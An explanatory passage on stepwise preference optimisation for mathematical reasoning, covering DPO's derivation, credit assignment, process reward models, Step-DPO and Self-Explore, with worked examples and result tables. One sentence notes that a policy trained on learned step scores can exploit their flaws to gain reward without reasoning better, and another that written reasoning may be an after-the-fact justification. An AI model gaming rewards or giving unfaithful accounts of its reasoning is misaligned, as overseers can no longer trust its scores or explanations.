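# Stepwise Preference Optimisation for Multi-Step Reasoning

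## Why train on steps instead of whole answers

Stepwise preference optimisation is a family of methods for training language models on problems that take several steps of reasoning, such as mathematical word problems and formal proofs. Each training example pairs a better and a worse continuation of the same partial solution, and training makes the model more likely to write the better one. Most of the methods adapt direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of complete answers. A "step" here is a piece of written reasoning, not a denoising step in an image generator.

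A solution with a wrong final answer often contains a lot of correct work, and a label on the final answer doesn't distinguish the correct steps from the wrong ones. How much this matters depends on how DPO uses the label.

### A solution as a chain of steps

A baker makes 5 trays of 12 rolls and 4 trays of 10 buns, sells every roll for 2 dollars and every bun for 3 dollars, and has spent 90 dollars on ingredients. What is the profit? A language model might write:

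1. There are 5 × 12 = 60 rolls.
2. There are 4 × 10 = 40 buns.
3. The rolls bring in 60 × 2 = 120 dollars.
4. The buns bring in 40 × 3 = 120 dollars.
5. The total income is 120 + 120 = 240 dollars.
6. The profit is 240 − 90 = 150 dollars.

Researchers call this kind of text a chain of thought. Telling a model to "think step by step" is often enough to produce one, and this tends to improve accuracy on arithmetic and logic. But Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* that the written steps may be inconsistent, or may be a justification after the fact that does not reflect how the model reached its answer. Every method in this field evaluates only the written text.

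Each numbered line is a reasoning step. The prefix of a step is the problem together with all the steps before it, so the prefix of line 4 is the problem plus lines 1 to 3. The model under training is the policy, a probability distribution over what comes next given a prefix. Because the model writes from left to right, the log-probability of a whole solution $y$ to a problem $x$ is a sum over its steps $s_1, \dots, s_n$:

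$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log \pi(s_k \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{k-1})$$

The last piece is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before training. It is used to measure how far training has moved the policy.

### How DPO learns from a pair

Before DPO, developers usually trained language models on people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first trained a separate reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to adjust the language model until its answers scored highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single loss on the language model itself has the same optimum and needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

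Their derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$ and that a judge picks answer $y_w$ over answer $y_l$ with probability

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give an even chance, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. Only the difference counts. In mathematics the judge is usually a program that compares the final answer with the known one, so there is little chance about its verdict, but the methods keep the formula anyway.

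The second ingredient is the goal that reinforcement learning from human feedback pursues, which is to earn reward without straying far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference probability of each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Write $\rho(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the log-ratio of an answer. Solving for the reward gives

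$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\rho(y) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

A policy therefore implies a reward: an answer counts as good to the extent that the policy gives it more probability than the reference model does. The constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute, but it is the same for any two answers to one prompt. In the Bradley-Terry difference it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, averaged over the preference pairs:

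$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y_w) - \beta\,\rho(y_l)\big)$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.693$. Suppose that after some updates the log-ratio is +0.5 for the preferred answer and −0.5 for the rejected one. The policy then gives the preferred answer about 1.65 times its reference probability and the rejected answer about 0.61 times. With $\beta = 0.4$, the term in brackets is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. Since $\sigma(0.4) \approx 0.599$, the loss has fallen to 0.513.

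A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same shift would lower the loss only to 0.644, and the gap between the two log-ratios would have to be 4 instead of 1 to reach 0.513. For a given $\beta$, the loss depends only on this gap. With $\beta = 0.4$, log-ratios of −0.5 and −1.5 also give 0.513, so DPO can reduce the loss even as the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was.

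Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both with the same weight. The weight is largest for pairs where the implied reward is still higher for the rejected answer; in the example it has dropped from $0.5\beta$ to about $0.4\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting can cause the model to degenerate.

### The credit assignment problem

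Now suppose the model uses the price of a roll for the baker's buns. Lines 1 to 3 are as before, but line 4 becomes 40 × 2 = 80 dollars. Line 5 then gives an income of 200 dollars, and line 6 gives a profit of 110 dollars. Because the final answer is wrong, whole-answer DPO uses this solution as the rejected one in a pair.

The preferred answer is a correct solution that the model wrote independently. It might work tray by tray. A tray of rolls brings in 24 dollars, so five bring in 120; a tray of buns brings in 30, so four bring in 120; and so on to 150. This solution contains none of the failed solution's first three lines. The failed solution's log-probability is a sum over its six lines, and the update lowers the whole sum with one weight. The update therefore treats lines 1 to 3, which are correct, the same way as line 4.

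If the preferred solution had opened with the same three lines, their terms would have cancelled, because the same text after the same prefix would appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The loss for that pair would then have depended only on what came after line 3. Stepwise methods deliberately use pairs that share their opening lines in this way.

The credit assignment problem is working out which parts of a long sequence deserve credit or blame for its result, and it was familiar in reinforcement learning well before language models. In DPO, it adds noise to training more than it misleads the model. A correct step like "there are 60 rolls" appears in both correct and incorrect solutions, so training raises its probability in some pairs and lowers it in others, and over many pairs these changes partly cancel. But the higher the ratio of correct steps to faulty ones, the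 more of each update is wasted.

Two groups saw signs of this in practice. In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) observed that most wrong answers in mathematics start correctly and go wrong partway through. Their models trained with whole-answer DPO remained poor at distinguishing preferred from rejected answers on held-out pairs, and the gap between the implied rewards soon stopped growing. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) trained models with whole-answer DPO on increasing numbers of synthetic problems and found that accuracy stayed largely flat. Both groups were proposing a replacement for whole-answer DPO, so they may not have tuned it as thoroughly as they could have. However, Setlur and colleagues cite several earlier works in which training on random pairs of right and wrong answers also did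 poorly unless the researchers added terms to the loss.

Training on whole answers becomes more of a problem as solutions get longer. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) says a typical chain of thought ranges from 500 tokens (word fragments) for an easy problem to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Some widely used reinforcement learning algorithms spread one final reward evenly over all these tokens, which Zhang describes as crude but workable for short texts.

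A right answer can also rest on a faulty step. Suppose the model writes 40 × 3 = 130 in line 4 and 120 + 130 = 240 in line 5. The two errors cancel, so the profit still comes out at 150, and a program that checks only the last number accepts the solution. Whole-answer DPO then makes both errors more likely. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example. The problem asks how many face masks a man needs for two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model calculated 6 masks a day, then reached the correct answer of 12 by stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

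Such passages do harm in training data. Setlur and colleagues found that models trained only on correct-answer solutions can learn to rely on incorrect or irrelevant steps in them, so much that adding more data leaves accuracy flat or even lowers it.

### Outcome labels, process labels and the value of a step

Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer, while process supervision gives it on the individual steps. Outcome supervision is easy to provide when a program can check the answer, but process supervision requires a person or a model to evaluate the reasoning.

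Either kind of label can train a reward model. An outcome reward model gives one score to a complete solution. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step, given the problem and the steps before it. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates PRMs whose scores predict whether a step is correct from those whose scores predict how much it contributes to reaching the right answer.

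The second quantity, the step value, is the probability of ending at the right answer after a given step. It is practical because nobody has to read the solutions to estimate it. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had a language model finish each partial solution eight times and counted how often the final answer was right. Each completion is called a rollout. If 6 of 8 rollouts from line 3 of the baker's problem reach the right answer, 150 dollars, the estimated value of line 3 is 6/8 = 0.75. Wang and colleagues call this the soft estimate. They also define a hard estimate, which is 1 if at least one rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise. They trained their PRM on the hard estimate because it was easier to use with standard software.

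Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate. The standard error of that 0.75 is about 0.15, so a neighbouring step with 5 successes out of 8 is hardly distinguishable from it. A step's value is also different from its correctness. The faulty line 4 might still have a value of 0.1, since the model sometimes corrects the wrong price later, and a valid step can have a low value if it leads to algebra that the model cannot finish. The value depends on the policy as well as the step, because a stronger model continuing from the same line would succeed more often.

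### Two early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of outcome and process supervision on a language task. The models in that study and in the work that followed have long been surpassed, so their scores are useful only for comparing methods.

The team used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of test problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems where human annotators found at least one wrong step in the reasoning. For the PRM, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 model-written solutions. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect, which yielded 9,856 step labels.

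The most outcome-based method was a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the model repeatedly generated solutions and trained on those with the right final answer. The simplest process-based method was supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to imitate human-written solutions line by line. At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one.

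| Training | Selection among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
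| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Outcome labels did almost as well on final-answer accuracy, and they needed only one to four tokens of supervision per question, compared with hundreds for a written solution. But after reinforcement learning on final answers alone, about one in five correct answers (19.8%) contained a faulty step. The trace figures are noisy because they rest on 200 problems per model and on raters who often disagreed. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both raters had to object and rises to 31.7% if one was enough. With this much noise, the small differences at the bottom of the table are not meaningful.

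The outcome reward model was trained only on final answers, yet its step-by-step scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own final-answer labels 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where faulty steps rarely lead to correct answers.

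The next year, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) argued more firmly for process supervision in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They moved to MATH, a set of much harder competition problems, and collected far more feedback. Human labellers rated each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first wrong one. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get the most out of expensive human labels, the team mainly showed labellers solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer.

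Lightman and colleagues trained the model that wrote the solutions only to use the line-by-line format. To test the reward models, they generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems and had each reward model pick one per problem. They report that the process reward model's choice was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. The ranking was the same on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, where the scores were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%.

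Those two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the main result does not isolate the effect of the kind of label. To isolate it, the team ran a smaller experiment in which they trained three series of small reward models on the same solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. One series was trained on the PRM's verdict on every step, one on its verdict on the whole solution, and one only on a check of the final answer. Models trained on step verdicts performed best at every data size. Those trained on whole-solution verdicts came second, ahead of those trained on answer checks.

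That ordering separates the two parts of the credit assignment problem. The gap between second and third place reflects solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, which the large PRM can catch but an answer check cannot. The gap between first and second reflects the benefit of knowing where a mistake is. Lightman and colleagues think this benefit explains most of the PRM's strength, because nearly every solution to a hard problem has an error somewhere, so being told that one more solution is wrong adds little. They also think their findings are consistent with those of Uesato and colleagues, since in their own data a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and the advantage of process supervision appears as the number of step labels grows.

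### From reward models to pairs of steps

Both studies used their step labels to train reward models, which then selected answers. Uesato and colleagues also used reward models to guide reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues did both with labels from rollouts. When their PRM supplied a reward after each reasoning step during reinforcement learning, the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With an outcome reward model, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%. Step-level feedback therefore improved the policy itself, but only by about two points more than outcome feedback did.

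Reinforcement learning with a process reward model (PRM) requires training a second model, running a reinforcement learning loop and collecting many step labels. The PRM's scores are also only learned approximations. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that a policy trained directly on these scores can exploit flaws in the approximation to gain reward without reasoning any better.

Stepwise preference methods drop some or all of this. The simplest need only pairs of steps and the DPO loss, with the prefix in place of the problem, and use no reward model or reinforcement learning. Others keep rollouts or a PRM to decide which step is better. In the baker example, a pair would be the correct line 4 and the faulty line 4, both following the same lines 1 to 3. The constant $Z$ cancels as before because the two steps share a prefix, and the probabilities of the three correct lines do not enter the loss.

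## Step-DPO: pairing the first wrong step with a correct one

Step-DPO is one of the simplest stepwise methods. Lai and colleagues take a solution that ended in a wrong answer, find its first wrong step, and pair that step with a correct one that a model wrote after the same prefix. They apply the DPO loss to the two steps and ignore the rest of both solutions.

### The loss

Let $x$ be the problem, $s_{1:k-1}$ the correct steps before the error, $s_l$ the wrong step in position $k$, and $s_w$ a correct step for the same position. The loss is

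$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Step-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(s_w \mid x, s_{1:k-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w \mid x, s_{1:k-1})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(s_l \mid x, s_{1:k-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l \mid x, s_{1:k-1})}\right)\right]$$

The fraction with $s_w$ is the probability of the correct step under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, given the problem and the opening steps. The fraction with $s_l$ is the same ratio for the wrong step. The loss falls as the policy makes the correct step more likely relative to the wrong one. As before, $\beta$ controls how far the policy moves from the reference model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset.

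This is the ordinary DPO loss with the prefix in place of the problem and single steps in place of answers. In the code that Lai and colleagues released, a script appends the correct steps to the prompt and passes the pair to a standard DPO trainer. They changed the trainer only by removing the end-of-text marker it normally adds to each answer. With the marker, the loss would include the probability of stopping after the step, but a step from the middle of a solution should not end the text.

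In the paper, $\beta$ is 0.5 for the 72-billion-parameter model and 0.4 for the others. In the released scripts, it is 0.4 for the 72-billion-parameter models and 0.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model, so it is unclear which values produced the published scores.

### Why the shared prefix cancels

Take two complete solutions, $y_w$ and $y_l$, that share their first $k-1$ steps. Let $\rho$ be the log-ratio of a piece of text given everything before it, and let $t_w$ and $t_l$ be whatever follows step $k$ in each solution. Because the log-probability of a solution is a sum over its steps,

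$$\rho(y_w) = \rho(s_{1:k-1}) + \rho(s_w) + \rho(t_w)$$

$$\rho(y_l) = \rho(s_{1:k-1}) + \rho(s_l) + \rho(t_l)$$

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two, and the prefix term drops out of it:

$$\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l) = \big[\rho(s_w) - \rho(s_l)\big] + \big[\rho(t_w) - \rho(t_l)\big]$$

Suppose the tails are left out and the log-ratio is +0.4 for the correct step and −0.6 for the wrong one. The difference is 1 whether the log-ratio of the prefix is +0.3 or −3, so with $\beta = 0.4$ the loss is 0.513 in both cases.

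Pairs for whole-answer DPO rarely share a prefix. Step-DPO uses pairs that do and cuts both texts off after step $k$, which removes the second bracket. The form of the loss stays the same.

Cutting off the rejected solution after its first wrong step avoids penalising later steps that follow correctly from the error. In the baker's solution, line 4 wrongly prices the buns at 2 dollars, but line 5 correctly adds 120 and 80. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat it as ambiguous whether such steps are wrong. In *ProcessBench*, a test of how well models find mistakes in mathematical solutions, they ask only for the earliest error.

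A drawback of the cut is that Step-DPO never trains directly on the tail of the preferred solution, which contains the correct steps that finish the problem. Step-DPO also doesn't hold the prefix's probability fixed. All the probabilities come from the same network, so an update aimed at step 4 can still change the probability of steps 1 to 3.

### Building the pairs

Lai and colleagues first collect model solutions whose final answer is wrong. They begin each of the model's solutions with "Let's think step by step. Step 1:", which leads the model to number its steps. The problems all have known answers and come from two collections of augmented mathematics problems and from AQuA, a set of algebra word problems.

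Next, a person or GPT-4 reads each solution from the top and stops at the first wrong step. That step becomes the rejected item, and the steps before it become the prefix.

Step-DPO then has the model continue from the prefix several times. It keeps the continuations that reach the known answer and takes the first step of each as the preferred item. The person or GPT-4 therefore only has to judge, not write a correction.

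The released scripts of Lai and colleagues draw 20 continuations from each prefix. If several reach the right answer with differently worded first steps, the scripts pair each of those steps with the same wrong step, so the dataset may contain fewer distinct errors than pairs. If no continuation succeeds, the scripts drop the problem. When the model succeeds from a prefix once in 100 attempts on average, the chance of at least one success in 20 is only about 18%. The pairs therefore come mostly from problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

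As with whole solutions, a right final answer doesn't guarantee that the new step is correct. Lai and colleagues therefore suggest a further check, again by hand or with GPT-4, to remove pairs whose preferred step is faulty. Among solutions with the right final answer, Zheng and colleagues found at least one faulty step in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Only some of these errors would fall in the one step that Step-DPO keeps, but the check clearly matters more as the problems get harder. The released scripts leave out this check, although a file name in the same repository suggests that the team did filter its own data.

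### How reliable are the error labels?

Finding the first error is hard even for people. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and gave them reference solutions. The first three annotators still agreed on only 59.4% of the flawed MATH solutions that made it into the benchmark, and the team had to bring in more annotators.

They also tested language models, scoring each by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on flawless ones. GPT-4o scored 63.6 on MATH, while o1-mini, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length, scored 88.9. GPT-4o probably does better in the Step-DPO pipeline, because the prompt that Lai and colleagues released gives the model a correct solution and tells it that the answer it is checking is wrong.

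If GPT-4o places the first error too late, the prefix already contains a wrong step. Few continuations will recover from it, so most such pairs never enter the dataset. If GPT-4o places the error too early, the rejected step is correct, but resampling easily finds another correct step to prefer over it, and nothing in the pipeline catches the mistake. The scripts make early placement somewhat more likely, because GPT-4o can label a step "correct", "neutral" or "incorrect", and the code rejects the first step labelled "neutral" or "incorrect".

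Later papers that use Step-DPO as a baseline may use a different kind of label. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) replaces GPT-4 with a Math-Shepherd-style process reward model trained on 3,600 solutions. The original Math-Shepherd model scored only 29.5 on the MATH part of ProcessBench, so a weak result for such a baseline could be due to its labels.

### A worked example

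Lai and colleagues illustrate the pipeline with a problem about remainders. It asks for the least positive integer $x$ for which

$$x + 4609 \equiv 2104 \pmod{12}$$

The symbol $\equiv$ means that both sides leave the same remainder when divided by 12. The model's solution, slightly shortened, was:

1. We know that $x + 4609 \equiv 2104 \pmod{12}$.
2. So $x \equiv 2104 - 4609 \pmod{12}$.
3. $2104 - 4609 = -2505$.
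4. We want a positive integer, so we add 12 until we get one: $-2505 + 12 \cdot 210 = 30$.
5. So $x \equiv 30 \pmod{12}$.
6. The least positive integer is $x = 6$.

The right answer is 3, so this solution counts as an error. Steps 1 to 3 are correct. Step 4 is the first wrong step, because $12 \cdot 210 = 2520$ and the sum is 15, not 30.

The model then continues from the end of step 3. In one continuation, the new step 4 divides −2505 by 12, which gives −208 with a remainder of −9, and adds 12 to the remainder to get 3. This continuation ends in the right answer, so its step 4 becomes the preferred step. The training example consists of the problem, steps 1 to 3, and the two versions of step 4.

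Steps 5 and 6 of the failed solution are valid given the 30 in step 4. Step-DPO does not penalise them, whereas whole-answer DPO would have made them less likely. But step 4 also contains sound reasoning, since adding multiples of 12 is a valid method and would have given 15, and then 3. Only one number is wrong, yet the update lowers the probability of the whole step, including the plan. Step-DPO therefore narrows the credit assignment problem to a single step but does not solve it within that step.

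### Results

The dataset has 10,795 pairs. Lai and colleagues trained models above 30 billion parameters for four passes over it, which takes about 340 updates at 128 pairs per update. They trained the 7-billion-parameter models for eight passes.

Most of their starting models were open models that they had first fine-tuned on 299,000 step-by-step solutions. They also applied Step-DPO to models that other developers had already trained to follow instructions or solve mathematics problems. The scores are the percentages of test problems solved before and after Step-DPO.

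| Starting model | Fine-tuned by | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-Base, 7B | The team | 52.9 → 54.1 | 86.7 → 86.7 |
| Qwen2, 7B | The team | 54.8 → 55.8 | 88.2 → 88.5 |
| Qwen1.5, 32B | The team | 54.9 → 56.9 | 90.0 → 90.9 |
| Qwen2, 57B | The team | 54.6 → 56.5 | 89.8 → 90.0 |
| Llama-3, 70B | The team | 56.9 → 59.5 | 92.2 → 93.3 |
| Qwen2, 72B | The team | 61.7 → 64.7 | 92.9 → 93.9 |
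| DeepSeekMath-RL, 7B | Its developer | 51.7 → 53.2 | 88.2 → 88.7 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | Its developer | 69.4 → 70.8 | 92.4 → 94.0 |

Step-DPO raised MATH scores by 1.0 to 3.0 points for the models the team fine-tuned, with larger gains for larger models. The gain on GSM8K was 0.0 to 1.1 points. DeepSeekMath-RL improved even though it had already gone through reinforcement learning, which suggests that the two kinds of training can complement each other.

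Lai and colleagues suspect that larger models have more unused ability for Step-DPO to bring out. However, the largest gain on MATH in their code repository is for one of the smallest models, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which improves by 5.6 points, from 53.0% to 58.6%.

Baseline scores also depend heavily on the prompt. Lai and colleagues list a published MATH score of 59.7% for Qwen2-72B-Instruct, but they measured 69.4% with their own prompt. That difference of almost ten points is about seven times the gain from Step-DPO. They used the same prompt before and after training, so the comparison in the table is still like for like, but scores from different papers are not comparable at this level of precision.

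The evidence on harder problems is limited. With Step-DPO, Qwen2-72B-Instruct went from 5 to 4 correct answers out of 30 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and the team's own fine-tuned Qwen2-72B went from 1 to 3. Differences of one or two problems mean very little. On Odyssey-MATH, another set of competition problems, the same two models improved by 3.1 and 2.8 points.

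In one example from Lai and colleagues, the model must count the integers $t$ whose square root lies between 2 and 3.5. Before Step-DPO, Qwen2-72B-Instruct correctly listed 5 to 12, then rejected 12, wrongly claiming it was not strictly less than 12.25, and answered 7. After Step-DPO, it kept 12 and answered 8. Lai and colleagues picked this example to show the method at its best, but the mistake is the kind of local error that the training pairs target.

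### Step-DPO against whole-answer DPO

To test whether training on steps works better than training on whole answers, Lai and colleagues trained the same two models with each method on 5,000 pairs. Gains over the starting model aren't enough evidence, since any further training might have helped. The scores are again for MATH.

| Model | No preference training | Whole-answer DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
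| Qwen2, 7B | 54.8% | 55.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2, 72B | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.1% |

Step-DPO scored 0.8 points higher on the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.6 points higher on the 72-billion-parameter one. Using the full dataset instead of 5,000 pairs left the smaller model at 55.8% and raised the larger model's score by 0.6 points.

It is harder to tell which part of the method produced the advantage, because the paper does not describe how the team built the whole-answer pairs. If the preferred answers were independent solutions, the comparison tests the combined effect of sharing a prefix and dropping everything after the first differing step. If both answers in a pair began with the same correct steps, the prefix terms cancelled in whole-answer DPO too, and the advantage came only from dropping the later steps.

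The paper also reports that Step-DPO produced a wider gap between the implied rewards of preferred and rejected items on held-out data. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy scores because, as *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out, the gap can grow while the probabilities of both items fall.

### The model's own steps against GPT-4's corrections

Lai and colleagues also tried having GPT-4 rewrite each wrong step, which would make the 20 continuations unnecessary. Starting from 54.8% on MATH, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 reached 55.1% with GPT-4's corrections as the preferred steps and 55.8% with steps sampled through the usual pipeline.

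The Step-DPO paper attributes the difference to the low probability that the model gives to text it didn't write. It says "gradient decay" then makes that probability hard to raise, and leaves the details to an appendix. The loss suggests how this might happen. If the model gives each token in a 50-token step a probability of 0.9, the whole step has a probability of about 0.5%. If GPT-4 phrases the step differently and the model gives each token a probability of 0.5, the step has a probability of about $10^{-15}$.

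Suppose training raises the log-probability of the preferred step by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. The model's own step goes from 0.5% to 1.4% and appears noticeably more often, while GPT-4's step is still so improbable that the model will practically never write it. The loss falls by the same amount in both cases because it depends only on the ratio to the reference model. The updates also shrink as the gap between the two log-ratios widens, so they can become negligible long before the model would produce GPT-4's step. The model may still learn something more general from the correction, which would fit the small gain to 55.1%.

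Taking the rejected steps from the model has a separate advantage. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of text that is already very unlikely moves probability towards common tokens, on which the model can then get stuck. The model's own mistakes are more likely to begin with, so lowering their probability does less of this damage. But this can't explain the 0.7-point difference if both versions of the experiment rejected the same kind of wrong step and differed only in the preferred step.

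*3D-Properties* (2024) found a similar pattern for whole answers. It compared four ways of making DPO pairs for MATH, with the preferred and rejected answers each coming either from the model being trained or from elsewhere. Training was most stable and worked best when both came from the model.

By this standard, much of Step-DPO's data may not have been on-policy. Lai and colleagues' data-building scripts sample from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and all the released training scripts, for models of 7 and 72 billion parameters, use the same set of 10,795 pairs. If the published results also came from that set, most of the models learned from steps that a different model had written. That could also explain the unusually large gain of Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the only model that would have trained on its own steps.

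### Are the differences large enough to trust?

MATH has 5,000 test problems, so an accuracy of 55% has a standard error of about 0.7 points from the sampling of problems. If two models were tested on separate sets of this size, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 1.0 point, and a lead of 0.8 points would be weak evidence that one model is better.

However, both models answered the same problems, which makes the comparison more precise. Only the problems that exactly one model gets right affect the difference. If these make up a share $d$ of the test, the standard error of the difference is roughly $\sqrt{d/5000}$. With $d$ = 10%, the standard error is 0.45 points, so a lead of 0.8 points is 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of about two.

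Step-DPO's 0.8-point lead over whole-answer DPO passes the threshold only if the two models differ on fewer than about 8% of the problems. For the 0.7-point lead of the model's own steps over GPT-4's corrections, the limit is about 6%. The 1.6-point lead at 72 billion parameters is safer, since it passes if the models differ on fewer than about a third of the problems. Lai and colleagues do not report how often the models differ. They also give only one score per model, so readers cannot tell how much the results would vary if the training were repeated with a different random seed.

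The evidence that Step-DPO improves on the starting model is much stronger. All eight models in the paper's main comparison improved on MATH. If the training did nothing and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all eight would rise only once in 256 times. The results are not fully independent, because the models share a test and probably their training pairs, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. GSM8K, with 1,319 problems and scores near 90%, is too small and too easy to add much evidence.

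Some outside evidence supports Step-DPO's advantage over whole-answer DPO. In *MDPO*, which proposes a rival method, Lin (2025) tested both on Qwen2-7B-Instruct and measured 54.2% on MATH before training, 54.6% with whole-answer DPO and 55.1% with Step-DPO. Step-DPO again came out ahead, but by only half a point, and its total gain of 0.9 points is far below the 5.6 reported in the Step-DPO repository for the same model.

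## Per-step DPO: finding bad steps by sampling continuations

Step-DPO relies on a person or GPT-4 to find the first wrong step. Where a program can check the final answer, sampled continuations (rollouts) can be used to find it instead. If a model continues a partial solution several times and never reaches the right answer, the last step of that partial solution is probably bad. Setlur and colleagues call DPO on such steps "per-step DPO", and they worked out how it relates to reinforcement learning. They took the basic method from Self-Explore, which came slightly earlier.

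### Self-Explore

In *Self-Explore*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on preference pairs generated by the models themselves. They first fine-tuned each model on the training solutions of GSM8K or MATH. They then used it to generate 100 solutions to every training problem and fine-tuned the original model on the correct ones (rejection fine-tuning). The resulting model served as both the reference model and the explorer, which is used to find bad steps.

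The explorer writes four continuations from the end of each step of a wrong solution. The first step from which all four fail is the "first pit". In the baker's solution, at least one continuation from each of lines 1, 2 and 3 would reach 150 dollars. If all four continuations from the faulty line 4 fail, line 4 is the first pit. The prompt is the problem plus lines 1 to 3, and the rejected text is line 4 alone. The preferred text is a correct continuation from line 3 to the answer, whereas Step-DPO would keep only the first step of that continuation.

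A pit may not be an error, since valid steps can have low values and four rollouts can all fail by chance. A step with a value of 0.5 fails all four rollouts about 6% of the time, and a step with a value of 0.1 about 66% of the time. With 32 rollouts, a step with a value of 0.1 fails all of them only about 3% of the time, so using more rollouts makes the test more lenient and moves the pit later in the solution.

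Hwang and colleagues saw this with Mistral-7B on MATH, where the average pit moved from step 1.9 with 4 rollouts to step 3.1 with 32. Accuracy did not improve, going from 17.5% to 17.1% on MATH and from 71.0% to 70.1% on GSM8K, which is within the noise. Their explanation is that a step from which the model rarely succeeds is worth avoiding even if success is possible.

Across three models, Self-Explore scored 10 to 13 points higher on GSM8K than ordinary fine-tuning, and 2 to 3.5 points higher on MATH. Part of these gains comes from the rejection fine-tuning. For DeepSeekMath-7B on GSM8K, the preference training accounts for about 7 of the 11 points.

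The team also varied the form of the pairs for DeepSeekMath-7B, which helps to separate the ingredients of the method:

| Preferred text | Rejected text | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate correct solution | Complete wrong solution | 74.8% | 34.9% |
| Correct next step | First pit | 75.7% | 35.8% |
| Correct continuation to the end | First pit and all later steps | 75.9% | 36.8% |
| Correct continuation to the end | First pit | 78.5% | 37.7% |

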